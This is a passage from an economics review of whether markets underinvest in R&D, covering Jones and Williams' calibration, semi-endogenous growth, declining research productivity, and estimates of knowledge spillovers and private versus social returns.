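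When new parts replace old ones, the inventor takes profit from the makers of the old parts, but will later lose profit to somebody else in the same way. The immediate gain outweighs the later loss as long as the interest rate is above the economy's growth rate, so replacement encourages too much research. It also restrains prices, because customers who find the new parts too expensive can keep using the old ones.

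Let b be the profit on all designs as a share of output, and let v be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas is 1 per cent larger. With g_A and g_Y for the growth rates of ideas and output, the shares of output that go to research are

market: b(1 + ψ)g_A / [r − g_Y + (1 + ψ)g_A],

best: λv g_A / [r − g_Y + (1 − φ)g_A].

These formulas show every distortion. Inventors respond to b, whereas society gains v. Because of replacement, the market's share includes ψ, both as extra profit and as the risk of losing it. The duplication parameter, λ, appears only in the best share, because no single firm notices that its research makes other firms' work redundant. The spillover, φ, is also missing from the market's share, because nobody pays inventors for helping later research.

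### The numbers and the result

Some parameters come directly from statistics. Labour receives 64 per cent of income, TFP grew by 1.25 per cent a year between 1948 and 1997, and research spending by industry grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1957 to 1997. Since TFP did not grow faster despite so much additional research, φ must be below 1, and λ determines its exact value. Jones and Williams assumed that a design lasts ten years on average before it is replaced, which is within the published range of four to 25 years.

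They inferred λ by dividing the return on one more dollar of research by the return on the average dollar. If all TFP growth comes from research, and industry spends 2.2 per cent of output on it, the average dollar adds about 57 cents a year to output. Studies of industries suggest that one more dollar adds at least 30 cents, which makes λ a little over 0.5. They considered this a lower bound, but reported results for other values too because the estimates are uncertain.

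These are their results for an interest rate of 7 per cent, roughly the average return on the stock market over a century:

| λ | Implied φ | Market's research, share of output | Best research, share of output | Best divided by market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 6.6% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.46 | 6.6% | 17.0% | 2.55 |

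At the values of λ that Jones and Williams prefer, 0.5 and above, the market does between 40 and 60 per cent of the optimal amount of research. These ratios are more believable than the levels, because a market outcome in which 6.6 per cent goes to research is three times the research spending that American industry recorded. Jones and Williams did think, however, that official figures miss a good deal of research.

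To see which distortion matters most, they removed one at a time and recalculated what the market would do:

| Distortion removed | Change in the market's research |
|---|---|
| Uncaptured buyer surplus | +140% |
| Knowledge spillovers | +16% to +36% |
| Creative destruction | −24% |
| Duplication, with λ = 0.5 | −50% |

Uncaptured buyer surplus matters most because designs directly contribute about 20 per cent of output (v), while their owners receive about 8 per cent (b). Owners therefore receive around 40 per cent of the direct contribution, which excludes anything others learn from the designs. If this is right, explanations of underinvestment that rely mainly on spillovers have the wrong emphasis.

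The exceptions occur when λ is low and the interest rate is high. A high interest rate reduces the weight of anything that happens later, including help to future researchers. With λ at 0.25 and interest at 10 per cent, the best amount of research under the formulas is about 70 per cent of what the market does. With λ at 0.5 and interest at 4 per cent, it is more than three times what the market does.

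Changing the share of labour or the growth of the workforce makes little difference. With the markup held at 1.39, λ at 0.5 and the interest rate at 7 per cent, the market still does too little research even if nine designs in ten replace existing ones and only one is really new. Jones and Williams left out imitation and the difficulty of raising money for uncertain projects, both of which would probably reduce private research further.

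Duplication is the weakest part of the calibration. An earlier study by Samuel Kortum put a parameter similar to λ at about 0.2, which in the formulas would mean that the market does about a fifth too much research. Jones and Williams discounted the estimate because it relied on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century while research was expanding. This is a reasonable objection to the evidence for 0.2, but it does not establish 0.5, which rests on measured returns that also have problems.

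### Research as a way of learning

In all these models, knowledge reaches other researchers free of charge. But Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. A company without its own scientists may not understand a competitor's discovery or know how to use it.

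Spillovers can give a firm more reason to do research if its own laboratory helps it use competitors' knowledge. Suppose that a laboratory would bring a firm $6 million if no knowledge leaked in either direction. Leaks to competitors reduce this to $3 million, which on the traditional view makes the laboratory less attractive. But competitors' knowledge leaks too, and the laboratory's staff can turn it into another $4 million. The laboratory now brings in $7 million, so the firm has more reason to build it than if no knowledge leaked.

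Cohen and Levinthal supported the argument with regressions. They found that research spending responds differently to how well firms can protect their results, and to how much there is to discover, depending on how easy it is to learn in the industry. This is evidence that learning matters for firms' decisions, but it does not show whether they spend enough.

Even when spillovers lead firms to do more research, they can still do less than would be best for society, because the firm in the example counts what it learns from others but not what others learn from it. Aghion and Jaravel also note in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015) that a gap can remain between what the market does and what a planner would choose. Markets may therefore still underinvest in research, but Cohen and Levinthal's argument weakens the common assumption that firms must be cutting back wherever knowledge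 leaks. It also suggests that stronger secrecy could reduce research in industries where firms learn a lot from one another.

### Is underinvestment the rule?

Montmartin and Massard (2013), in *Is financial support for private R&D always justified?*, reviewed the theory and evidence and concluded that nobody had shown that firms systematically underinvest in R&D. They agreed with Jones and Williams that where firms do invest too little, the main reason is that they don't capture all the surplus their buyers receive. Their doubts about the size of the shortfall came mostly from four calibrations published between 2004 and 2007, each of which changed part of the model.

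The most radical of these, by Diego Comin, questions how much growth comes from research. Comin reasoned that outsiders will keep starting research projects until the profits no longer cover the cost. American firms spent only about 2 per cent of national income on research, so the new ideas could not have been worth much. On this calculation, research explains about a tenth of productivity growth, and actual spending is close to the best amount.

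Jones and Williams had credited research with all of TFP growth, so the disagreement is very large. A tenth of 1.25 per cent growth, divided by spending of 2.2 per cent of output, is less than 6 cents a year per dollar of research. Since additional research should not be more productive than the average, this is inconsistent with studies in which an extra dollar adds 30 cents. Either those studies are badly wrong or Comin's method misses most of the benefit. The second is quite possible, because the method starts from what firms are willing to spend, and firms do not spend for benefits that go to others. Montmartin and Massard themselves note that Comin's model of innovation limits how large the spillovers can be.

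The other three results are less of a threat to the conclusion that research is too low than to estimates of how low it is:

- María Alvarez-Pelaez and Christian Groth separated the markup from the gain that comes with a greater variety of goods. Underinvestment in the United States remained plausible but was much smaller than Jones and Williams had found.
- Ana Reis and Tiago Sequeira added a cost that firms ignore, which is that new technology makes some of people's existing skills obsolete. Too much research then became about as plausible as too little.
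- Holger Strulik allowed for two kinds of research, one creating new products and the other improving old ones, and for growth in workers' skills. The best total was between 0.91 and 1.03 times the market's.

The planner in Strulik's model would employ nearly the same number of researchers as the market but assign them very differently, so the result is not an argument for leaving research to the market. The total can be close to right even when there is too much research of one kind and too little of the other, and a general increase in spending would do little to correct either problem.

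The 2025 Nobel Prize background paper reaches a firmer conclusion than Montmartin and Massard, stating that the evidence clearly points to growth being too slow in the economy as a whole. Two of the three studies it cites for this are by Jones and Williams, so it does little to settle a dispute about their assumptions. It also says that some firms or industries may still do too much research because of business stealing, and that a uniform subsidy is therefore not the best policy.

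Data on individual firms support this concern. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Good Rents versus Bad Rents*, distinguish between firms that have high profit margins because their innovations are large improvements and those that have them because they produce cheaply. Using data on prices and productivity in French manufacturing, they estimate that a planner could make the economy grow faster by moving research towards the firms that make large improvements. The gain would be larger if those firms could freely license their inventions to the low-cost producers.

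## Does more research raise growth for ever, or only income?

In Romer's 1990 model, more research raises the growth rate for ever. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the number of researchers in the industrial countries had multiplied during the twentieth century while growth stayed roughly constant. In his modified model, research still drives growth, but a permanent increase in research raises incomes without raising their long-run growth rate.

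### The scale effect

In Romer's model the stock of ideas grows at the rate δR, where R is the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Economists call this a scale effect. Suppose a constant share of people do research and the population grows by 1 per cent a year. Growth that starts at 2 per cent a year should then reach 4 per cent after about 70 years and 8 per cent after about 140.

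*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2020) reports that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. If TFP had grown by 1 per cent a year at the start, Romer's equation would imply growth of 23 per cent a year by the end. In fact, TFP grew somewhat more slowly at the end than at the start.

Older history fits the scale effect better than the twentieth century does. Michael Kremer showed in 1993 that the prediction agrees with evidence from before the twentieth century, going back to 1 million BC. But Jones (1998) pointed out in *Growth* that Kremer also showed that the same evidence agrees with the modified model, so it can't be used to choose between the two models.

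### What φ does to growth

In the general knowledge production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, Romer set both exponents to 1. Jones let φ be lower. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas,

g_A = δ R^λ / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, more researchers push growth up and a larger stock of ideas pulls it down. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g_A. Setting these equal gives

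g_A = λn / (1−φ).

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If ideas grow faster than this rate, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and growth slows, and if they grow more slowly, growth picks up. The share of people who do research does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the long-run rate. With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and 1 per cent more researchers each year, ideas eventually grow by 2 per cent a year whether 1 per cent of the population does research or 10 per cent.

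The table shows what happens to the output of one researcher when the stock of ideas doubles.

| φ | New ideas per researcher | Percentage growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 50% |
| −1 | Down 50% | Down 75% |

If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth, and a rising number makes growth accelerate without limit. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but not enough to sustain the growth rate unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries hinder research more than they help it, because they have used up the easier opportunities.

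A strongly negative φ might make growth unsteady. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which some knowledge becomes obsolete each year. If the stock of knowledge gets too large, discovery becomes so hard that it no longer makes up for the losses. The stock then shrinks, discovery becomes easier again, and the cycle repeats. They chose their parameter values to stress-test the theory, so these cycles are a possibility rather than a forecast.

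Growth in models like Jones's is called semi-endogenous. Firms choose how much research to do, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and that number cannot outgrow the population for ever. Growth in Romer's model is fully endogenous because more research raises the growth rate permanently.

If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth in a semi-endogenous model would fall towards zero. With φ at −2.1, roughly the value implied by American data, growth of 2.8 per cent a year would halve in less than 12 years. That is too soon for Romer to dismiss the slowdown as a distant concern.

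A country can delay the slowdown by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research. Jones argued in 2021 that this had helped keep American growth well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years, and that growth could slow markedly once the gains from these changes run out. He also saw forces that could counter the slowdown, including artificial intelligence and talented people in China and India who had lacked the chance to do research.

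### Spreading research over more products

Several economists tried to remove the scale effect while keeping the result that policy can change long-run growth. Young published one solution in *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), and Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt developed similar models. All three assumed that a larger economy makes more kinds of product and that researchers divide their efforts among these products.

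Suppose an economy has 1,000 products and 10,000 researchers, or ten for each product. If the population doubles, and the numbers of products and researchers double with it, each product still has ten researchers and its quality improves no faster than before. But if a subsidy doubles the share of people who do research, each product has 20 researchers and its quality permanently improves twice as fast. This economy can also keep growing without population growth.

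Jones replied that the result holds only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products is proportional to L^ε, where L is the population, then researchers per product are proportional to L^(1−ε), which is constant only if ε is 1. With ε at 0.5 and population growth of 1 per cent a year, the rate of quality improvement would double about every 140 years, so the scale effect would return. With ε at 1.5, the rate would halve about every 140 years, and eventually only population growth would keep incomes rising. The result also requires φ to be 1 for each product, so the model makes two exact assumptions where Romer made one.

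This problem is less serious than it sounds if both exponents are merely close to 1, because growth would then change only slowly. Peretto has cited a large literature in which product variety and population rise together. Researchers can check whether φ is close to 1 within a single product.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues checked it by measuring research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of effective researchers. They calculated the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of college graduates. A field that spends $1 billion when graduates earn $100,000 therefore has 10,000 effective researchers. Under this measure, spending that rises only as fast as graduates' pay counts as constant effort. Less talented researchers also count for less, provided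 they earn less.

If φ is 1, research productivity should be constant. The table gives some of their results.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
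| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| TFP of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, or about 35 per cent growth a year. To keep up this pace, chipmakers and their suppliers needed 18 times as much research at the end of the period as at the start. On a narrow measure of research, the increase was eightfold. Counting only Intel's research, it was 347-fold, because Intel did just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, make chip research look more productive than it is, so they could explain the fall in its productivity only if they had become less helpful to chipmakers.

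The crop figures in the table cover only research on better seeds. Adding research on pesticides and other protection makes the declines smaller, and for cotton, research productivity then rises. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs and years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. They measured research effort against each disease by the number of published clinical trials. The years of life saved per 100,000 people associated with each cancer trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, to more than eight, then fell to just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues' claim in the journal version that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is therefore a little too strong, although the exceptions are few.

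These results count against the models with a growing number of products, since a chip or a maize plant is a single kind of product and in these models should have constant research productivity. Bloom and colleagues also studied listed American companies, because a defender of the models could answer that each firm makes its own variety and that the number of firms has grown. In 469 firms that they could follow over three decades, research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell ninefold on average and stayed roughly constant in only about 4 per cent. Sales are a poor measure of ideas, and listed firms are an unusual group, so the chips and crops are the better evidence.

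Research that creates entirely new products could still have constant productivity if all the additional researchers had gone into improving old ones. Bloom and colleagues thought this unlikely because a growing economy would have good reason to put more people into creating new products too.

The speed at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to φ. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year for chips and by about 5 per cent for the whole economy, yet chips had the higher φ. If λ is 1, dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth that the research achieved gives 1−φ. For chips, growth was 35 per cent, so 1−φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, 1−φ is above 3, so φ is below −2. Research productivity fell quickly for chips because the industry expanded its research so fast, probably in response to demand from many other industries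 for better chips.

### The dispute over the measures

The published estimate of 1−φ for the whole economy is 3.1 when λ is 1, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports, and 2.4 when λ is 0.75. The estimate in the 2017 working paper was 3.4. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom, Jones and colleagues adjusted for wages in two other ways and got 2.5 and 2.6. Romer's model requires 1−φ to be zero, and all of these estimates are well above that.

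*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, raises a more basic problem. The calculation assumes that research causes productivity growth, which the raw data do not particularly support. If TFP had grown by 1.25 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to research, while research effort grew by 4.3 per cent, the same method would still put 1−φ at 3.4. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but it does not help Romer's model, in which a 23-fold increase in research should have had an obvious effect on growth. The industry studies that Jones and Williams used are better evidence that research raises productivity at all.

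The meaning of "harder" is also disputed. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues themselves wrote that a more accurate question would be whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If φ is 0.5, for example, researchers find more ideas each year as knowledge accumulates, but research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it still falls.

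Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to nearly all American firms with employees and separated two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s a firm that spent 1 per cent more on research got 0.26 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it got 0.48 per cent more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that remained after allowing for patents declined. As one possible explanation, Fort and colleagues suggest that firms now gain less from each other's ideas.

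Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret and patents differ greatly in value. Fort and colleagues partly dealt with the differences in value by also counting citations and breakthrough patents, which gave similar results. Their evidence makes it doubtful that researchers are finding fewer ideas. But one would expect patents per dollar to rise with any φ above 0, so the increase does not show that φ is 1. Romer's equation could be right about the whole economy only if other forces had cancelled more than 20 percentage points of growth a year.

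The two sets of results are easier to reconcile when ideas are measured in the same units. Jones and Williams put φ at 0.46 when λ is 1, while Bloom and colleagues put it at −2.1. But Jones and Williams counted designs, and in their calibration 1 per cent more designs raises TFP by only about 0.2 per cent. If we measure ideas by TFP instead, their growth rates for research and TFP (3.5 and 1.25 per cent) give a 1−φ of 2.8, close to the 3.1 implied by Bloom and colleagues' estimate. A negative φ measured in TFP therefore does not mean that knowledge spillovers have disappeared, because earlier ideas can still help researchers produce more new ones while each new one adds a smaller percentage to productivity.

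### Doubling research for good

If 1−φ is 3.1 and λ is 1, research effort has to rise by 3.1 per cent a year for ideas, measured by TFP, to grow at a steady 1 per cent a year. Now suppose the country doubles its research and effort keeps rising at the same rate from the higher level.

Growth immediately doubles to 2 per cent. But the faster A rises, the harder further growth becomes, and the growth rate falls back towards 1 per cent. It gets there when A^3.1 is twice as high as it would otherwise have been, which makes A higher by a factor of 2^(1/3.1), or 1.25. Half of this 25 per cent gain arrives within about 19 years. (For a very small increase in research it would take 22.)

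The table compares this with Romer's model, in which the number of researchers is constant before and after the doubling.

| Years after the doubling | Growth, φ = −2.1 | Gain in productivity, φ = −2.1 | Growth, φ = 1 | Gain in productivity, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 2.0% | 65% |
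| 100 | 1.0% | 24% | 2.0% | 172% |
| In the end | 1.0% | 25% | 2.0% | No limit |

After ten years the difference is too small to distinguish from the effects of recessions and measurement errors, so one country's experience with a research subsidy would not settle the argument. The final gain becomes 32 per cent if we use 2.5 instead of 3.1, and 23 per cent if we use 3.4.

Duplication mainly affects how quickly the gain arrives. The historical data determine the ratio of λ to 1−φ much better than either of them separately. If λ is only 0.5, the same data imply that 1−φ is about 1.55. The final gain is then still 25 per cent, but the first half of it takes about 43 years.

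### Paying for a higher level of income

A subsidy can be worthwhile even if growth eventually returns to its old rate, because income stays higher. Suppose a country that spends 2.5 per cent of its output on research permanently doubles that share, giving up another 2.5 per cent of output every year. If φ is −2.1, λ is 1 and firms can use new ideas at once, the yearly gain exceeds the yearly cost within three years. With an interest rate 4 percentage points above the economy's growth rate, the present value of the gains is about 3 times annual output, and that of the costs is about 0.6 times.

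The case for a subsidy still depends on how much of the benefit goes to others. In the model of Jones and Williams, population growth determines the long-run growth rate of income, but firms usually do too little research. Correcting this would raise income at every later date without changing its long-run growth rate.

If φ were 1, the same doubling would be worth more than eight years' output instead of three. So φ matters a great deal for how much a government should spend on research, but the case for spending something does not depend on growth rising for ever.

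## How much do firms gain from each other's research?

A firm doesn't pay for what it learns from a competitor's research, so company accounts don't show the value of spillovers. Economists have to estimate it from what happens to other firms when one firm does more research. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), there is still little consensus on how to do this or on how large the benefits to society are.

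Knowledge spillovers are hard to measure, partly because firms in the same field often benefit from the same events. If demand for batteries suddenly rises, battery makers sell more, and they also spend more on research because the market looks promising. Each firm's sales then rise along with its competitors' research, even if no firm has learned anything from another. Business stealing, in which a firm loses customers to a competitor with a new discovery, can also hide spillovers. The same discovery may teach the firm something useful, and if the gain and the loss are about equally large, neither will be visible in the firm's results.

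### Patent citations

Patents cite earlier inventions, so they sometimes record how knowledge spread. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used these citations to test whether inventors learn more from people nearby. Counting local citations would not have been enough, since a chip patent from Silicon Valley gets many local citations partly because so many chip designers work there.

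To account for the clustering of industries, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original invention. If, say, 15 per cent of the citing patents and 5 per cent of the controls came from the inventor's own city, clustering would explain only 5 of the 15 percentage points. They found that citing patents were more likely than the controls to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original invention.

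The comparison depends on well-matched controls, and a technology class can cover quite different inventions. When Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the comparison in 2005 with narrower classes, citations still tended to stay within a country, but the evidence that they stay within a state or city largely disappeared.

Citations are also an imperfect record of learning. Patent examiners add some of them, so the inventor may never have heard of the earlier work, and other citations serve a legal purpose. Engineers learn a great deal that they never cite. Even a perfect record would show only that knowledge had moved from one firm to another, not what it was worth to the firm that received it.

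### Closeness in technology and closeness in the market

In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated how much firms gain from each other's research, using data on 705 American listed companies from the early 1980s to 2001. They separated spillovers from business stealing with two measures of how close firms are to each other.

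A firm's research can help firms that use similar technology and hurt firms that compete for the same customers. A statistical analysis can separate these effects because the two groups of firms often differ. A computer maker and a chip maker may patent in the same fields without competing for customers, so the computer maker should benefit if the chip maker does more research. Two drug companies may sell treatments for the same disease that come from unrelated branches of chemistry, so more research by one mostly hurts the other.

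For closeness in technology, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen used a measure that Jaffe had introduced in 1986. If a_c and b_c are the shares of firm A's and firm B's patents that fall in technology class c, then

closeness = Σ a_c b_c / √(Σ a_c² × Σ b_c²).

The result is 1 if the two firms divide their patents among the classes in the same way and 0 if they have no class in common. Suppose that half of A's patents are for batteries and half for motors, while half of B's are for batteries and half for sensors. Their closeness is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If B has a research stock of $200 million, it adds $100 million to the pool of research A might learn from. A's technology pool is the sum of every other firm's contribution. A's rival pool is calculated with the same formula, but using shares of sales in each industry instead of shares of patents.

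One weakness of the formula is that it allows no learning between different classes, even ones as obviously related as computer processing and computer input/output. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen also tried a measure that treats two classes as related if the same firms often patent in both.

They then estimated how a firm's results change when either pool grows. They compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes that affected all firms in the same year. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015, although the patent data ended in 2006. The table shows the percentage change in each outcome when a pool grows by 1 per cent. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

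| Outcome for the firm | Technology pool, 2013 study | Technology pool, 2019 study | Rival pool, 2013 study | Rival pool, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to assets | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.42 | 0.28 | (0.04) | −0.08 |
| Sales from the same labour and capital | 0.19 | 0.24 | (−0.01) | (−0.01) |
| Research spending relative to sales | (0.10) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

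The results are roughly what one would expect if the two measures work. Research by technologically similar firms makes a company more valuable and more productive. Research by rivals lowers its market value but has no clear effect on its productivity, because a firm that loses customers still knows how to produce. With the broader measure of closeness, which allows for learning between related classes, both effects on market value are about 60 per cent larger.

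Firms also spent slightly more on their own research when others did, which is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's argument about learning. In the 2019 study, a 10 per cent larger technology pool was associated with about 1.3 per cent more research relative to sales. (The article's text gives 12.5 per cent, which is ten times what the estimate implies.) The effect weakened over time and was indistinguishable from zero after 2010.

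### Using tax changes to rule out shared luck

Even with two measures of closeness, growing demand can look like a spillover, because battery makers all do more research when their market is growing. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in tax incentives. If a state makes research cheaper, firms with laboratories there will do more of it for a reason unrelated to demand for batteries. If technologically similar firms elsewhere then become more productive, a spillover is the most likely explanation.

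In the version that Lucking and colleagues used, the cost of research relative to a world without credits is

(1 − credit − tax) / (1 − tax),

where both rates combine state and federal rules. With a corporate tax rate of 25 per cent, a 10 per cent credit lowers the cost of research by about 13 per cent. The inventors' locations on a firm's patents show roughly how much of its research takes place in each state, so the same change in the law affects some firms much more than others.

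When Lucking and colleagues counted only the changes in research that these tax rules predict, the effect of the technology pool on market value fell from 0.32 to 0.10. Much of the original estimate therefore probably reflected shared luck, such as investors' enthusiasm for a whole field. But the pool's effect on productivity rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.29, and the effect of rivals' research on market value stayed the same.

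This is the best evidence in these studies that one firm's research makes others more productive. It would be less convincing if states tended to introduce generous credits just when their main industries were about to do well, because similar firms in other states may then have done well anyway.

### The estimated returns

To turn these percentages into returns, Bloom and colleagues asked how much output one more dollar of research adds. Let Y/G be output per dollar of accumulated research, and let e_own and e_tech be the percentage increases in a firm's output when its own research stock or its technology pool grows by 1 per cent. If all firms are alike, then

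social return = (Y/G) × (e_own + e_tech).

The private return leaves out what others learn but includes the business that a firm takes from its rivals. With e_rival for the percentage fall in market value when the rival pool grows by 1 per cent,

private return = (Y/G) × (e_own + ½ e_rival).

The factor of one half comes from assuming that rivals lose half of this value because they sell less and half because prices fall.

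In the 2019 study, the median firm has $2.345 of sales for each dollar of accumulated research, so the social return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231), or 57.7 per cent a year. The private return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043), or 13.6 per cent. In the original study, the social return was 55.0 per cent and the private return was 20.7 per cent. The social return was therefore about 2.7 times the private return in the first study and 4.2 times in the second. Most of the change comes from a smaller estimate of what a firm's own research adds to its output.

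The social return was also fairly stable over time. Lucking and colleagues put it at 64 per cent in 1985 and about 60 per cent in 2015, although spillovers looked larger for a while around the dot-com boom, especially in market values. Research productivity has fallen a lot, so each researcher now adds a smaller percentage to productivity, but a percentage point is worth more in a larger economy, and the two changes have roughly cancelled out.

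These averages do not apply equally to all firms. Business stealing was strongest in pharmaceuticals, probably because companies develop "me-too" drugs that resemble a competitor's product. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms generate lower social returns, because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer other firms can use their results.

### What happens when a rival loses a sale

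In the 2019 calculation, only about 3.5 percentage points of the 13.6 per cent private return come from the firm's own additional output. The other 10 points come from business taken from rivals, which the method treats as a pure transfer to the innovator. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that this misstates both returns.

The innovator gains much less than the value of the sales it takes. Suppose it wins $120 of business and its price is 20 per cent above its marginal cost. The transfer method counts the full $120 as its gain, but making the goods costs $100. To sell more, it also has to lower its price for existing customers. A firm that maximises profit has already expanded until the margin on another sale just offsets the loss from that price cut, so a little more business is worth almost nothing to it. A small innovator's gain from a cheaper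 process is mainly the saving on the goods it was already making.

When a sale moves from one firm to another, society is left no better or worse off only if the two firms have the same markup. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day. The worker makes goods worth $130 at a rival that charges 30 per cent above cost, but goods worth only $110 at an innovator that charges 10 per cent above cost. If the innovator expands and hires this worker away, society loses $20 a day, and that loss does not show up in the innovator's profit. If the innovator had the higher markup, society would gain, but the innovator would not collect that gain either.

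A rival's market value is a poor guide to this loss, because the rival's profit also falls when prices fall, which benefits its customers. In Okumura's model of the American economy in 2015, lost output accounts for 76 per cent of rivals' lost profit in the median case, rather than half. Using 76 per cent in the 2019 formula would raise the private return to about 19 per cent and lower the ratio from 4.2 to 3.1. But the formula would still credit the innovator with the full price of its rivals' lost sales. Okumura instead compares the change in society's welfare with the change in the innovator's own profit, which is what a firm considers when deciding how much research to do.

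The next table shows how this changes the ratio of social to private returns for 831 firms, using Bloom and colleagues' earlier estimates of spillovers.

| Method | Social return divided by private return |
|---|---|
| Rivals' lost sales credited to the innovator | 2.62 |
| No credit for rivals' lost sales | 5.01 |
| Private return measured as profit | About 5.3 |
| Social return measured as welfare | 6.24 |

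Most of the increase comes from removing the credit for rivals' sales. The last step adds the markups of firms further along the supply chain, which also produce more when the innovator does, and the effects of moving workers between firms. The higher ratio therefore means that firms collect less of the value of their research, not that more knowledge leaks out than economists had thought.

Okumura is right that profit is the relevant private return, but the figure of 6.24 depends heavily on the model. Other assumptions about how firms compete and where one market ends give ratios between 5.4 and 6.9. The model's markups are also only weakly correlated with those that economists measure (0.09 to 0.20 across firms). And in the model, an innovator takes almost four times as much business from its rivals as Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply. So the ratio is probably above 2.62, but its size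 is still very uncertain.

### Small innovators without spillovers

When Okumura leaves spillovers out of the model, the social return averages only 1.14 times the private return. This is not enough to justify the research, because a dollar of research costs society about $1.20. The people and equipment it uses would otherwise have made goods that sell for 20 per cent more than they cost.

Small innovators do worst in this calculation. Larger firms in a market tend to charge higher markups, so when a small firm expands, it usually draws workers from firms where they produce more value. Firms with less than 5 per cent of their market do 40 per cent of the research in the model. For at least 91 per cent of that research, the benefit to society is smaller than the cost unless others learn from it.

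The case for subsidising small innovators therefore rests on knowledge spillovers. Once Okumura includes spillovers, the social return exceeds the cost for 99.7 per cent of the research done by the firms that generate them. These firms do only 59 per cent of all research in the sample. They exclude firms with very few patents, because Okumura had too little information to estimate who learns from those firms' work. Many of the smallest innovators probably have very few patents, so the evidence is thinnest for the firms that most need spillovers to justify a subsidy.

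### Do firms already pay for what they learn?

Pere Arqué-Castells and Daniel Spulber have raised a different objection, that some of the measured spillovers are not spillovers. Firms license and sell patents to one another and set up joint research projects, and companies that patent in the same classes are the most likely to make such deals. If a computer maker pays to license a chip maker's patent, the method still counts the computer maker's gain from that research as a spillover.

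Lucking and colleagues reply that their estimates can still identify true spillovers. If the computer maker paid as much for a licence as it gained from it, its market value would not rise, so any increase must be a benefit beyond what it paid. They make the same argument for productivity, as long as output is measured as value added, which excludes payments for licences.

But the social return of 57.7 per cent comes from an equation that uses sales rather than value added, so it may include gains that firms have paid for. The reply works better for market value, but the estimated spillover in market value shrank by two thirds when Lucking and colleagues used tax changes to measure it. The standard data on listed firms omit most licensing deals, so it is hard to say how much these payments matter.

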